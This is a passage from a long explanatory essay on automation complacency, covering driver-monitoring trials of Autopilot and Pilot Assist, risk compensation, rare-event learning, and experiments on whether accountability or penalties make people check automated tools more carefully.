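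Drivers were also penalised when they did what the manual asked. In about half of the silent reminders where researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers have less reason to follow the rule if they are penalised anyway.

The lockouts are the best evidence for tougher measures. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out are effective deterrents, especially for people who repeatedly ignore the road for long periods. They cite an earlier survey in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. But only four of the 14 drivers were locked out, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The fall from nine lockouts to one was largely due to this driver, who learned after repeated penalties to respond in time.

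That driver presumably knew that cameras were filming every trip, and still got locked out a dozen times. Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds, which suggests that they had not seen or understood the message. According to the survey, many owners misunderstand what a lockout is, and a penalty that people don't understand can't deter them in advance. A lockout can still protect them afterwards, even if it teaches them nothing, because having to steer for the rest of the trip gives them back the ordinary feedback of driving.

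It is unclear whether the drivers were safer at the end of the month. They had fewer long lapses of attention and more short ones. Long glances away from the road are more dangerous than short ones, so this could be an improvement. But as IIHS points out, lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes comes closer than a steering-wheel sensor to measuring whether the driver is watching the road. A driver who reads a message with one hand on the wheel can pass the steering-wheel sensor's check, while one who watches the road with relaxed hands may fail it. With a camera, the easiest way to avoid a reminder is to face the road, so the penalty encourages at least part of the right behaviour and the driver gains less from learning the sensor's timing.

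Neither of the two 2024 trials tested this. The Volvo used a steering-wheel sensor, and the Tesla had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time. Cameras also have limits, because people can look straight at something without taking it in, as Duley's participants did. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. Camera monitoring could therefore prevent much of the phone use seen in the Volvo trial but do little for a driver who stares at the road while thinking about work.

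The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave nearly all of 14 carmakers poor ratings for their driver monitoring in its trials, according to Motor1's news report *IIHS*.

The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is planning to study a more ambitious kind of driver monitoring. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes a prototype that would combine data on where the driver is looking, the driver's heart rate, how the car is being handled and whether the driver has glanced at hazards. The last measure is promising because a driver can't satisfy it just by facing forwards. In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that prevents drunk or impaired driving, but by June 2026 the regulator had not issued the standard.

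The proposed experiment would have 48 people each complete four 10-minute drives in a simulator, with a distracting task on a nearby tablet. Its short length is a weakness, because two of the three groups in the Volvo trial became careless only after the first two weeks, and drivers in the Tesla trial needed about a week to learn the timing of the reminders. A 40-minute experiment may show whether the prototype detects distraction and whether people find it annoying, but not whether they learn to get around it.

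### Crash rates and exposure

Crash data don't yet show whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that, as of a 2026 visit to the institute, IIHS had seen no safety benefit from combining adaptive cruise control with lane centring. By contrast, automatic emergency braking was associated with 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes. It acts only in an emergency and leaves the driving to the driver, so drivers have little opportunity to become complacent.

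IIHS's president, David Harkey, was a little more hopeful in July 2026. WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) quotes him as saying that partial automation can improve safety, though the institute worries that it will enable more distraction. The two statements are compatible, since a system that prevents some crashes and causes others may show no overall benefit.

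Crash counts mean little without exposure, which is the number of miles driven and the driving conditions. Drivers use partial automation mostly on highways, which have the lowest rates of fatal crashes. Suppose manual drivers crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles elsewhere, and drive the same number of miles on each. Their overall rate is two crashes per million miles. If a system has no effect on safety but 90% of its miles are on highways, its rate will be 1.2 crashes per million miles, and it will look 40% safer only because of where drivers use it.

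Comparing cars with and without the system avoids this problem because it includes all their miles, but it dilutes the system's effect. The Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist on for about 23% of their highway driving time. If it had changed their risk by a fifth while it was on, their total highway risk would have changed by less than 5%, which is easy to miss among differences in who buys the cars and how they drive. A finding of no benefit could therefore hide a modest benefit or harm.

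Serious crashes are also rare. By the rule of thumb Lijo uses for AI drafts, a system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one per 100 million miles. The Volvo and Tesla trials covered about 21,000 miles in total, so they can show how drivers behave but not how often they crash.

Operators of driverless taxis must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but Harkey said that the taxis have driven only a fraction of the miles that people have, and that gathering enough data could take several more years. Even then, the data would be of little use for studying complacency, because nobody in the car is supposed to be supervising.

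In medicine, penalties that scared people away from a tool that improves their accuracy would do harm, but there is no comparable evidence that partial driving automation makes drivers safer. If the threat of punishment led drivers to leave it off, they would lose some comfort on long journeys, but current evidence does not show that they would be less safe.

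## How a reliable tool changes the risk people perceive

Two groups of drivers in the Volvo trial became careless with Pilot Assist only after two weeks, presumably because they had learned from using it that little went wrong. Learning from experience is reasonable, but experience with a reliable tool misleads users about the risk.

### Learning from failures that rarely happen

Suppose a tool gets 1% of its answers wrong and a hundred lawyers each use it 50 times. About 61 of them will get no wrong answers (0.99^50 is about 0.61), about 30 will get one, and the rest will get two or more. If each lawyer estimates the error rate from their own results, the average estimate will be about right, but most of them will think the tool is safer than it is. After 100 uses each, about 37 will still have had no wrong answers.

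This assumes the lawyers notice every error they meet. In Parasuraman's experiments, people caught a third of the failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. At that rate, the chance of noticing no error in 100 uses rises from 37% to 72%. For a lawyer who checks one answer in ten, and has no other way to learn of errors, the chance is 90%. Lawyers who check less notice fewer errors, so the tool seems more reliable, which seems to justify checking even less.

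People also treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 students pairs of gambles for small sums. Half of the students read the odds. The others pressed two buttons, as often as they liked, to see sample outcomes before choosing. In one pair, which resembles the decision whether to check a tool, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average (3.2 points). Of the 25 students who read the odds for this pair, 16 chose the certain loss, compared with 7 of the 25 who used the buttons.

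Most students had sampled too little, with a median of 15 presses per pair. Across all the pairs, 78% had seen the rare outcome less often than its probability implied, so their choices may have been sensible given what they had seen. But later experiments that controlled for this found that people still gave rare events too little weight in their choices, even though the same people overestimated the events' likelihood when asked. A user may therefore give a realistic estimate of a tool's error rate and still behave as if it never failed.

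In a repeated choice between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people at first preferred the certain loss but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016) notes that describing the odds leads people to give rare events more weight, mostly when they have little experience but also when they have some. A warning about a tool's errors should therefore work best on new users.

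Penalties probably lose their force in the same way, because most people only hear or read about them. A lawyer who reads about a colleague's $25,000 fine may take it very seriously for a while. But if the tool errs 1% of the time and one uncaught error in five leads to a penalty, the lawyer has an 82% chance of skipping 100 checks without being penalised. That experience makes skipping checks seem safe. Publicising new cases regularly might do more to counter this than doubling the fine.

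### Spending a safety gain

People who judge a tool correctly may also take more risk, because it really has made them safer. In a 1975 study of American car safety standards, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would exchange some of the extra safety for "driving intensity", so the standards brought no overall gain. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, says that later work has proved his results wrong.

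The general idea, risk compensation, has outlived those results. It means that when a behaviour or device lowers the chance of harm, people do something else that raises it. The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis goes much further, holding that people have a preferred level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at it. If this were true, a better tool could not reduce accidents for long. The only lasting remedy would be to change how much risk people want, which would be a strong argument for penalties.

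Wilde's evidence includes countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, recounts his argument that drivers were more cautious at first and accidents fell, until people found that the danger was smaller than they had thought. However, drivers learning something unfamiliar would probably start cautiously and then relax even if they weren't trying to keep risk at a set level.

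Anti-lock brakes provided a better test. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl examined the prediction that careless driving would cancel the brakes' benefits. Over three years, Munich taxis with the brakes crashed about as often as taxis without them, or slightly more often by some accounts. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. also report that people in a simulation more than compensated for a change in risk, though only on specific driving behaviours.

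The case against homeostasis is stronger. Wilde noted that American road deaths per head of population showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, reply that drivers can't plausibly sense the national death rate, so they can't be adjusting their driving to hold it steady. The rate also fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18% by the time they wrote. Wilde's figures imply that people travelled about nine times as far by the end of the period, but that doesn't show that they drove each kilometre more recklessly.

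In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) tested whether drivers cancel out the entire safety benefit of driver assistance by taking more risks. They used accident records and registrations for all cars in Texas from 2010 to 2018. Different versions of the same model received driver assistance, such as automatic braking and lane warnings, in different years, so the researchers could compare very similar cars with and without it. Driver assistance reduced the risk of an accident by 11% to 14% and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. These figures already include the effect of any extra risks that drivers took because of the technology. The comparison assumes that people didn't choose the better-equipped versions just to get driver assistance, and the researchers found no sign that they did.

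Partial compensation has better support, and a study of face masks shows how it may work. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), experimenters asked more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions. The pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, participants came 12% to 18% closer to a masked character, but those whose estimate of the risk did not change kept about the same distance. Even under extreme assumptions, standing closer never cancelled the mask's protection.

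Drivers also give up some of their safety to go faster. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* reports that drivers exceeded the limit 95% of the time with adaptive cruise control and 77% of the time without it. The study had only 40 drivers, all from the Boston area, according to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed*. Drivers choose the speed they set on cruise control, so these drivers almost certainly knew what it was.

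The effect varies by tool. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* describes an analysis of 195,743 cars. Those with lane-departure and collision warnings had 5% more speeding events than cars without such systems, while those with blind-spot detection had 9% fewer. Both effects grew with time. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) found that in Israel, drivers of car models with warning systems got more speeding tickets, but only where those drivers were prone to other violations, as measured by parking tickets. This is weaker evidence of cause, because buyers of different models may differ in other ways. Still, if everyone had the same risk thermostat, adjusting their behavior to keep perceived risk constant, the results should not depend so much on the type of warning or the type of driver.

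Only a modest version of risk compensation has survived criticism, in which people sometimes give up part of a safety gain they notice to get something they want. O'Neill and Williams accept that better brakes may encourage faster driving because drivers can feel the difference, but they expect no such response to airbags. A car that steers itself is about as noticeable as a safety aid can be, and it lets the driver attend to other things as well as drive faster.

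Insurance records don't show how much of the safety gain from automation drivers lose by paying less attention. IIHS reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and that adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further benefit. Drivers may have offset the benefit of ProPILOT Assist by paying less attention, or the system may not have made driving safer in the first place.

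### Stated trust and actual checking

If false confidence were the main cause of complacency, people who say they trust a tool should check it less, but the evidence that they do is weak. In one study, people who scored higher on the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about trust in cash dispensers and other machines, were worse at detecting failures, but only in one subgroup. The correlation in that subgroup was –0.42, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in detection. Bagheri and Jamieson found no link between stated trust and monitoring.

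Bailey and Scerbo found a link between trust and poor monitoring only when they pooled their data. Pooling can produce a correlation that is weak evidence about individuals. If everyone trusts a more reliable system more and watches it less, trust and poor monitoring will be correlated across systems, even if the most trusting users of each system watch it as carefully as the others do.

The gap arises partly because people rate a tool while they are thinking about it but neglect it while they are thinking about something else, as Skitka's students perhaps did. Similarly, people in the experiments on rare events overestimated the probabilities of those events but gave them too little weight in their choices. Trust can also come from careful checking, as when an accountant trusts a program after testing it for a year. An employer who screened staff for complacency by asking how much they trust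 their software could easily pick out the wrong people.

Knowing about the danger in general doesn't protect people much either. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, surveyed 100 airline captains, and more than half named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. But a captain can believe this about pilots in general without noticing their own complacency during a flight. Similarly, the simulator pilots who remembered warnings that had never appeared made that mistake despite knowing the right rule for diagnosing an engine fire.

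Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) report in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that malfunction is the most frequent concern about every level of automation among American drivers in general. Many of these drivers know the technology mainly by description, so Hertwig's results suggest that they somewhat exaggerate the risk of its rare failures. Regular users learn from experience to underestimate that risk.

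### Leaving the matter to the machine

People give a tool some authority before they have any experience with it. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people expected an automated aid to make fewer errors than a human aid at a visual search task. Someone who believes the machine is the better judge has good reason to defer to it and may see little point in checking its work. This preference for machines isn't universal. In the experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

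People may also feel that the machine has taken over part of the responsibility, as Skitka's more error-prone students tended to. This feeling could remove most of the tool's benefit. Suppose a person working alone misses 3% of events and a tool misses 6%. If the person stays just as alert when the tool is on, only 0.18% of events get past both. If the person instead misses 41% of the events that the tool misses, as Skitka's students did, about 2.5% get past both, which is barely better than the person alone.

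A carmaker that relies on the driver to catch the system's mistakes may be making the first calculation while the driver acts on the second. The driver expects the car to give a warning, but the manual is written for a driver who doesn't need one.

### Whether reassured people know they are taking a risk

Drivers without automation often know that what they are doing is dangerous. In a survey by AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, 94% of drivers called texting or emailing at the wheel very or extremely dangerous, yet 28% had texted while driving. Even if the other 6% had all texted, at least 22% of drivers had done so despite considering it that dangerous.

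Automation changes the risk people perceive. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 604 owners about three systems. The owners said which activities they did at least sometimes, and which they considered safe, with the system on and off. Their answers about texting on a phone were as follows.

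| System | Text with it off | Call this safe | Text with it on | Call this safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | 14% | 2% | 49% | 60% |
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 18% | 3% | 44% | 32% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) | 10% | 2% | 19% | 14% |

At least four-fifths of the owners who texted while driving with the systems off did not call it safe. With Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist on, that minimum fell to about a quarter. With Super Cruise on, it fell to zero, so every owner who texted may have thought it was safe. Among Super Cruise owners, 53% were also comfortable letting the car drive while they didn't watch the road, as were 42% of Autopilot owners and 12% of ProPILOT Assist owners.

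Some owners may have called texting safe to justify a habit they already had. The three groups also differed in age and other respects, and Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the survey can't show how much each system influenced its owners' beliefs. David Harkey, quoted in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, suggests that design and marketing may contribute to the misconceptions. If so, punishing drivers doesn't address one source of the problem.

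Seeing the system make mistakes does not seem to reliably reduce complacency. Almost half of the Autopilot owners (48%) had had to intervene suddenly when the car did something unexpected, twice the share in either of the other groups. Yet they were far more comfortable than ProPILOT Assist owners with not watching the road. The survey included only drivers who had survived any such incidents. A driver who brakes in time may conclude either that the car is fallible or that its mistakes are easy to catch.

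Professionals who use AI report a similar pattern. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. These results may not be better evidence for the role of trust than the monitoring experiments, because respondents described both their own confidence and their own thinking. The researchers didn't measure whether respondents had caught the AI's errors, and people can't report checks they never thought to make.

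Safety equipment may increase risk taking even in people who don't realize they are wearing it. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants did laboratory tasks while wearing an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in the helmet took more risks, although they thought of it only as a mount and it could not have protected them from anything in the task. A single laboratory result is weak evidence, but if it holds, people take some of the extra risk without making a decision that the threat of a penalty could influence.

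So people reassured by a reliable tool know about some of the risks they take. Drivers who set the cruise control above the speed limit know they are taking a risk, as do most people who text in an ordinary car. Many owners who text with the system on know they are holding a phone but think it harmless. A penalty for causing a crash will do little to deter them, because they don't expect to crash. A penalty for using the phone could still work, since they only have to notice that they are using it and believe they will be caught. Even that may not be enough. In AAA's survey, 58% of drivers thought the police would catch them driving 15 mph over the limit, yet about half had done it in the past month. A driver whose attention has drifted with both hands on the wheel hasn't noticed any danger or offence, so neither penalty gives that driver a reason to pay attention.

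## Experiments on accountability, rewards and penalties

Most of the experimental evidence on whether pressure restores vigilance comes from studies of accountability, which is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone else, with or without a penalty. Much less comes from studies of punishment, because accountability is easier to create in a laboratory. A researcher can't prosecute a participant for missing a warning, but can tell them that someone will ask about it afterwards.

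### Students who expected an interview

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 181 people who were not pilots did simulated flight tasks with an aid that sometimes failed. The researchers told one group that nobody was recording its performance. They told people in four other groups that they would have to justify their overall performance, their accuracy, their speed or how well they kept a moving target centred, depending on the group. People accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors. People accountable for speed or for tracking the target showed no such improvement.

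This is the best experimental evidence that pressure on the user can reduce automation bias. It also helps explain why Skitka's team found no significant difference earlier when it ordered students to verify every instruction from a similar aid. Those students had been told to check but had no reason to expect anyone to ask them about it. Expecting a conversation may therefore reduce the bias more than a rule does, even if the conversation has no bad consequences.

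The results for speed and tracking are less encouraging. Someone who expects to defend their speed has good reason to accept the aid's advice, because checking takes time. Most employees are accountable for several things at once, and a manager can see a slow worker every day but a missed failure only when it does harm. Even with a heavier penalty for rare errors, employees would still face this steady pressure to be quick. A hospital might reduce errors more by relaxing its targets for scans read per hour than by increasing penalties.

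Shah and Bliss (2017) tested accountability in a smaller experiment with a much worse tool. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. If the researchers divided the students evenly among the four conditions, each had only 13 people. Even the better aid was wrong 20% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence about more reliable tools.

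### Pilots who already felt accountable

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report a similar test with professional pilots, using the simulated flight on which nearly every pilot shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, whichever group they had been in. An earlier conference abstract by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), gives the same result for both students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable.

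The pilots sorted themselves into those who felt accountable and those who didn't, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study therefore doesn't establish that accountability works once people take it to heart. Suppose half of all pilots are meticulous and miss 40% of unannounced failures, while the other half miss 70%. Suppose also that 80% of the meticulous pilots and 20% of the others say they feel accountable, and that this feeling has no effect on anyone's checking. The pilots who feel accountable will then miss 46% of failures and the rest will miss 64%. If the researchers assign accountability at random, each group will contain the same mix of pilots, and both will miss 55%. This is the pattern found in the study of pilots, and here it appears without any benefit from accountability.

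The pilots' feeling of responsibility could also be a result of checking. They reported it after the flight, when those who had checked carefully could see themselves as responsible for the automation. The same doubt applies to Skitka's earlier finding that students who shifted responsibility to the aid made more errors.

Self-selection can't explain the result of the experiment with 181 non-pilots, because the researchers decided who was accountable. The most plausible reason the same kind of pressure worked on them and not on pilots is that pilots are already accountable. They have licences, examiners and passengers, and an interview with a researcher adds little to that. If so, a harsher penalty might add little too. Alternatively, the pilot study may have been unable to detect a modest benefit. For example, the false engine fire could hardly reveal any difference between the groups, because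 almost everyone in both made the error.

### Accountability with little or no benefit

In the experiment with 181 people, the non-accountable group believed that nobody was recording anything, which is rare in real work. They may have relaxed more than usual, in which case the experiment partly shows the harm of removing all accountability. Doubling the penalty for a pilot or radiologist is a different change, because they already have a good deal of accountability.

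Wilkins (2019) used a similar comparison in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Forty people played a 16-minute game in which they and a computer agent each ran a hospital and could lend each other doctors, nurses and surgeons. Half had read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard drive had broken and no data was being collected. An unplugged drive lay next to the computer to make the story convincing.

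| Measure | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients the agent treated | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients the participant treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the total was not. Accountable people became more generous to the agent and treated fewer patients themselves. They didn't report more effort or a heavier workload, and they felt slightly less prepared to justify their decisions, though these differences could easily be due to chance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2020), the journal version, is named after the clearest effect.

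The agent didn't give wrong advice that the players could have caught, so the game didn't directly test complacency. But it shows that accountability can change visible behaviour without clearly improving the overall result. An interview about strategy may have encouraged players to make choices they could easily defend, such as lending staff to a busy partner.

*Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment with a more ordinary comparison group. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, played the role of personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that scored each applicant. The dashboard made three mistakes per job, such as overrating two applicants who lacked an essential qualification. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' records.

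One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Measure | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
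|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on how much they checked or how well they chose, but the result doesn't rule out a large effect. For the first job, they opened an estimated two or so more pages, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from four fewer to eight more, and eight more would nearly double the number opened. The task was also easy enough that every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room for improvement.

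In a questionnaire, participants in the third group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but the software's record of their clicks shows no clear sign of extra checking. People can apparently believe that responsibility has made them more careful when it has barely changed what they do.

The warning about errors did somewhat better. It increased checking on some measures, as the threshold model predicts for people who raise their estimate of e. But it didn't significantly improve people's choices, even though those who received it rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). Across all participants, those who opened more records chose better, so the warning either prompted too little checking or led people to check the wrong records.

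Students in an experiment may expect to be evaluated whatever the instructions say, which would make the comparison group accountable too. If that is why the personnel study found no effect, added accountability may also have little effect in most jobs, where workers already expect to be evaluated. Accountability pressure has worked best when compared with no accountability at all.

### Accountability for the process or for the outcome

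A person can be accountable for how they worked (process accountability) or for how things turned out (outcome accountability). A lawyer under process accountability has to show that they looked up every citation, while one under outcome accountability faces questions only if a citation turns out to be false. Most individual penalties for automation errors are based on outcomes, since the authorities get involved after a failure has caused harm.

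Many psychologists have preferred process accountability because they worry that people who answer only for results become anxious, think less flexibly and stick to failing plans. Two of them compared accountability for results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which motivates without guiding. The same problem may explain why the responsibility instruction in the personnel experiment failed, since it emphasised the selection decision. But the group given that instruction also expected questions about its reasoning, so the explanation fits only partly.

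A ten-month forecasting experiment reached the opposite conclusion. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 people who answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned the forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their process, or both equally.

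The Brier score measures accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The average forecast scored 0.277 for people accountable for outcomes, 0.330 for those accountable for process alone, and 0.297 for those accountable for both. The advantage of outcome accountability grew over time. However, forecasters who answered for their reasoning process wrote explanations that were more useful to others.

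In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability scored 0.411 and those accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. The gap is large, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups were not well matched and that assignment to the unaccountable group wasn't random. That group also received no training or feedback. The lack of training seems not to have mattered, because outcome-accountable forecasters did equally well without it, but the lack of feedback may have mattered a great deal.

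The two groups also received different feedback, which may explain some of the benefit credited to outcome accountability. Forecasters accountable for outcomes received accuracy scores about three times a month, while those accountable for process learned how events turned out but didn't receive a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended.

Unlike forecasters, people who use reliable tools don't get frequent results to learn from. Suppose two lawyers each handle 100 answers a year from a tool that errs 0.1% of the time. The careful one catches 90% of its errors and the careless one catches 10%. The chance that an error gets past them in a given year is about 1% for the careful lawyer and about 9% for the careless one. An employer who looks only at that year's outcomes would find nothing wrong with 91% of careless lawyers, and those lawyers would learn nothing from the outcomes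 either.

Process accountability suits rare failures better, because an employer can look at how a lawyer handled any of the 100 answers, including the 99 or 100 that were right. But the process is hard to measure well. Half of the process score in the forecasting experiment came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts, clicking on news stories and including links. Someone could do all of these without thinking very hard. Chang and colleagues didn't tell forecasters exactly which activities counted, which made the score harder to game. Tesla drivers, by contrast, soon discovered what Autopilot's sensor was measuring and provided only that. The other half of the score came from trained raters, with about 11 judging an average explanation, which few employers could afford.

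*Check the box!* suggests that an employer can also make outcomes less rare by deliberately putting errors into a tool and pointing them out to users who overlook them. If the two lawyers each received ten such errors a year, the careful one would catch about nine and the careless one about one. Within a year, the employer and the lawyers themselves could tell who was careful. This would provide outcome accountability without harming a client, and it would raise the certainty of detection far more than a heavier fine could.

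### Rewards for finding something rare

Visual search experiments are the closest laboratory studies of what happens when people have a material reason not to miss a rare event. A participant looks at a crowded picture and reports whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a well-known experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this "low prevalence effect" in searches of mammograms, skin lesions and driving scenes.

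Someone who reviews the output of a tool that errs 1% of the time is also searching for a target with 1% prevalence. Real-world prevalence is often lower. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put it well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

Incentives do seem to help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that attaching a reward to targets reduces the low prevalence effect, and the 2025 study found that intrinsic motivation and false feedback also reduce it. These results favour penalties more than most of the accountability experiments do, because they suggest that inability to see rare targets isn't the only reason people miss them. But participants in a search task know they must judge every picture themselves, with no automation to tell them it is clear or to act for them. The studies therefore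 support incentives for baggage screeners more than for drivers who have stopped looking at the road.

Other remedies for missed targets don't involve incentives. *Graded prioritisation* cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous response. Some of them had presumably pressed the wrong key out of habit and seen the target a moment later. Reason calls this kind of error a slip, and letting people undo it helps more than threatening them. The same paper cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs of observers missed fewer targets than single observers. In Skitka's experiment with students, however, adding a second crew member made no significant difference.

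### More care or more alarms

A frightened reviewer can miss fewer errors just by raising the alarm more often, without looking more carefully. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the ability to spot errors from the willingness to report them.

Suppose a reviewer feels some suspicion about each of a tool's answers. Wrong answers seem more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer queries every answer that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. Suppose also that suspicion follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, with means two standard deviations apart. Of the tool's 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong.

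| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers queried |
|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | 70 of 100 | about 690 of 9,900 |
| Lower criterion, same care | 90 of 100 | about 2,340 of 9,900 |
| Same number of false alarms, more care | 90 of 100 | about 690 of 9,900 |

The last two reviewers miss equally few errors. The one who takes more care has become better at telling errors from right answers, perhaps by opening the sources, so the curves are further apart, at about 2.8 standard deviations. The one with the lower criterion is no better at this than before, and queries about 82 more right answers for each additional error caught.

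Penalties can easily produce the lower criterion. A reviewer who only wants to minimise costs should query an answer when

L > (right answers ÷ wrong answers) × (cost of a needless query ÷ cost of a miss),

where L is how many times likelier that level of suspicion is for a wrong answer than for a right one. In the example, L is about 2.59 at the original criterion and 0.57 at the lower one. The reviewer will therefore make the change if the penalty for a miss rises about four and a half times while the cost of a query stays the same. No additional attention is involved.

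Lowering the criterion is sometimes right. If each query takes a lawyer a minute, 82 queries may be worth making to catch one invented citation, but the same number may not be justified if each one means recalling a healthy woman for a biopsy. A penalty for misses alone doesn't account for the time and harm that false alarms cause, and the reviewer has a strong incentive to shift these onto other people.

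The same calculation makes Wolfe's results look less poor. Suppose his participants also had a false alarm rate of 7% when half of the pictures contained a target. People with the same ability who tried only to make as few mistakes as possible would have missed about 53% of targets at 1% prevalence, because "nothing there" is almost always the right answer. The actual participants missed only 30%. Some of what looks like inattention may therefore be a sensible response to the rarity of targets, and a reward for finding them gives people a reason to respond differently. Caruso and colleagues' paper is a meta-analysis of such shifts in the criterion and the role of feedback in them.

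A penalty may make people better at spotting bad advice from automated tools, or just more suspicious of all advice. To tell which, researchers need to count false alarms, where people reject good advice, as well as misses. An accountability experiment that reports only a fall in omission and commission errors doesn't show which change occurred. More suspicion would still help a pilot who shuts down engines because of false warnings, but it could make things worse for a doctor whose AI is usually right.

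### People with nothing at stake

Most participants in these experiments lose nothing if they follow wrong advice, so complacency in the laboratory may be partly boredom or indifference. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, make this argument about studies of AI that explains its recommendations. They report that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of those nine paid online crowd workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with relevant expertise tasks that weren't part of their jobs. Where experts did realistic work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

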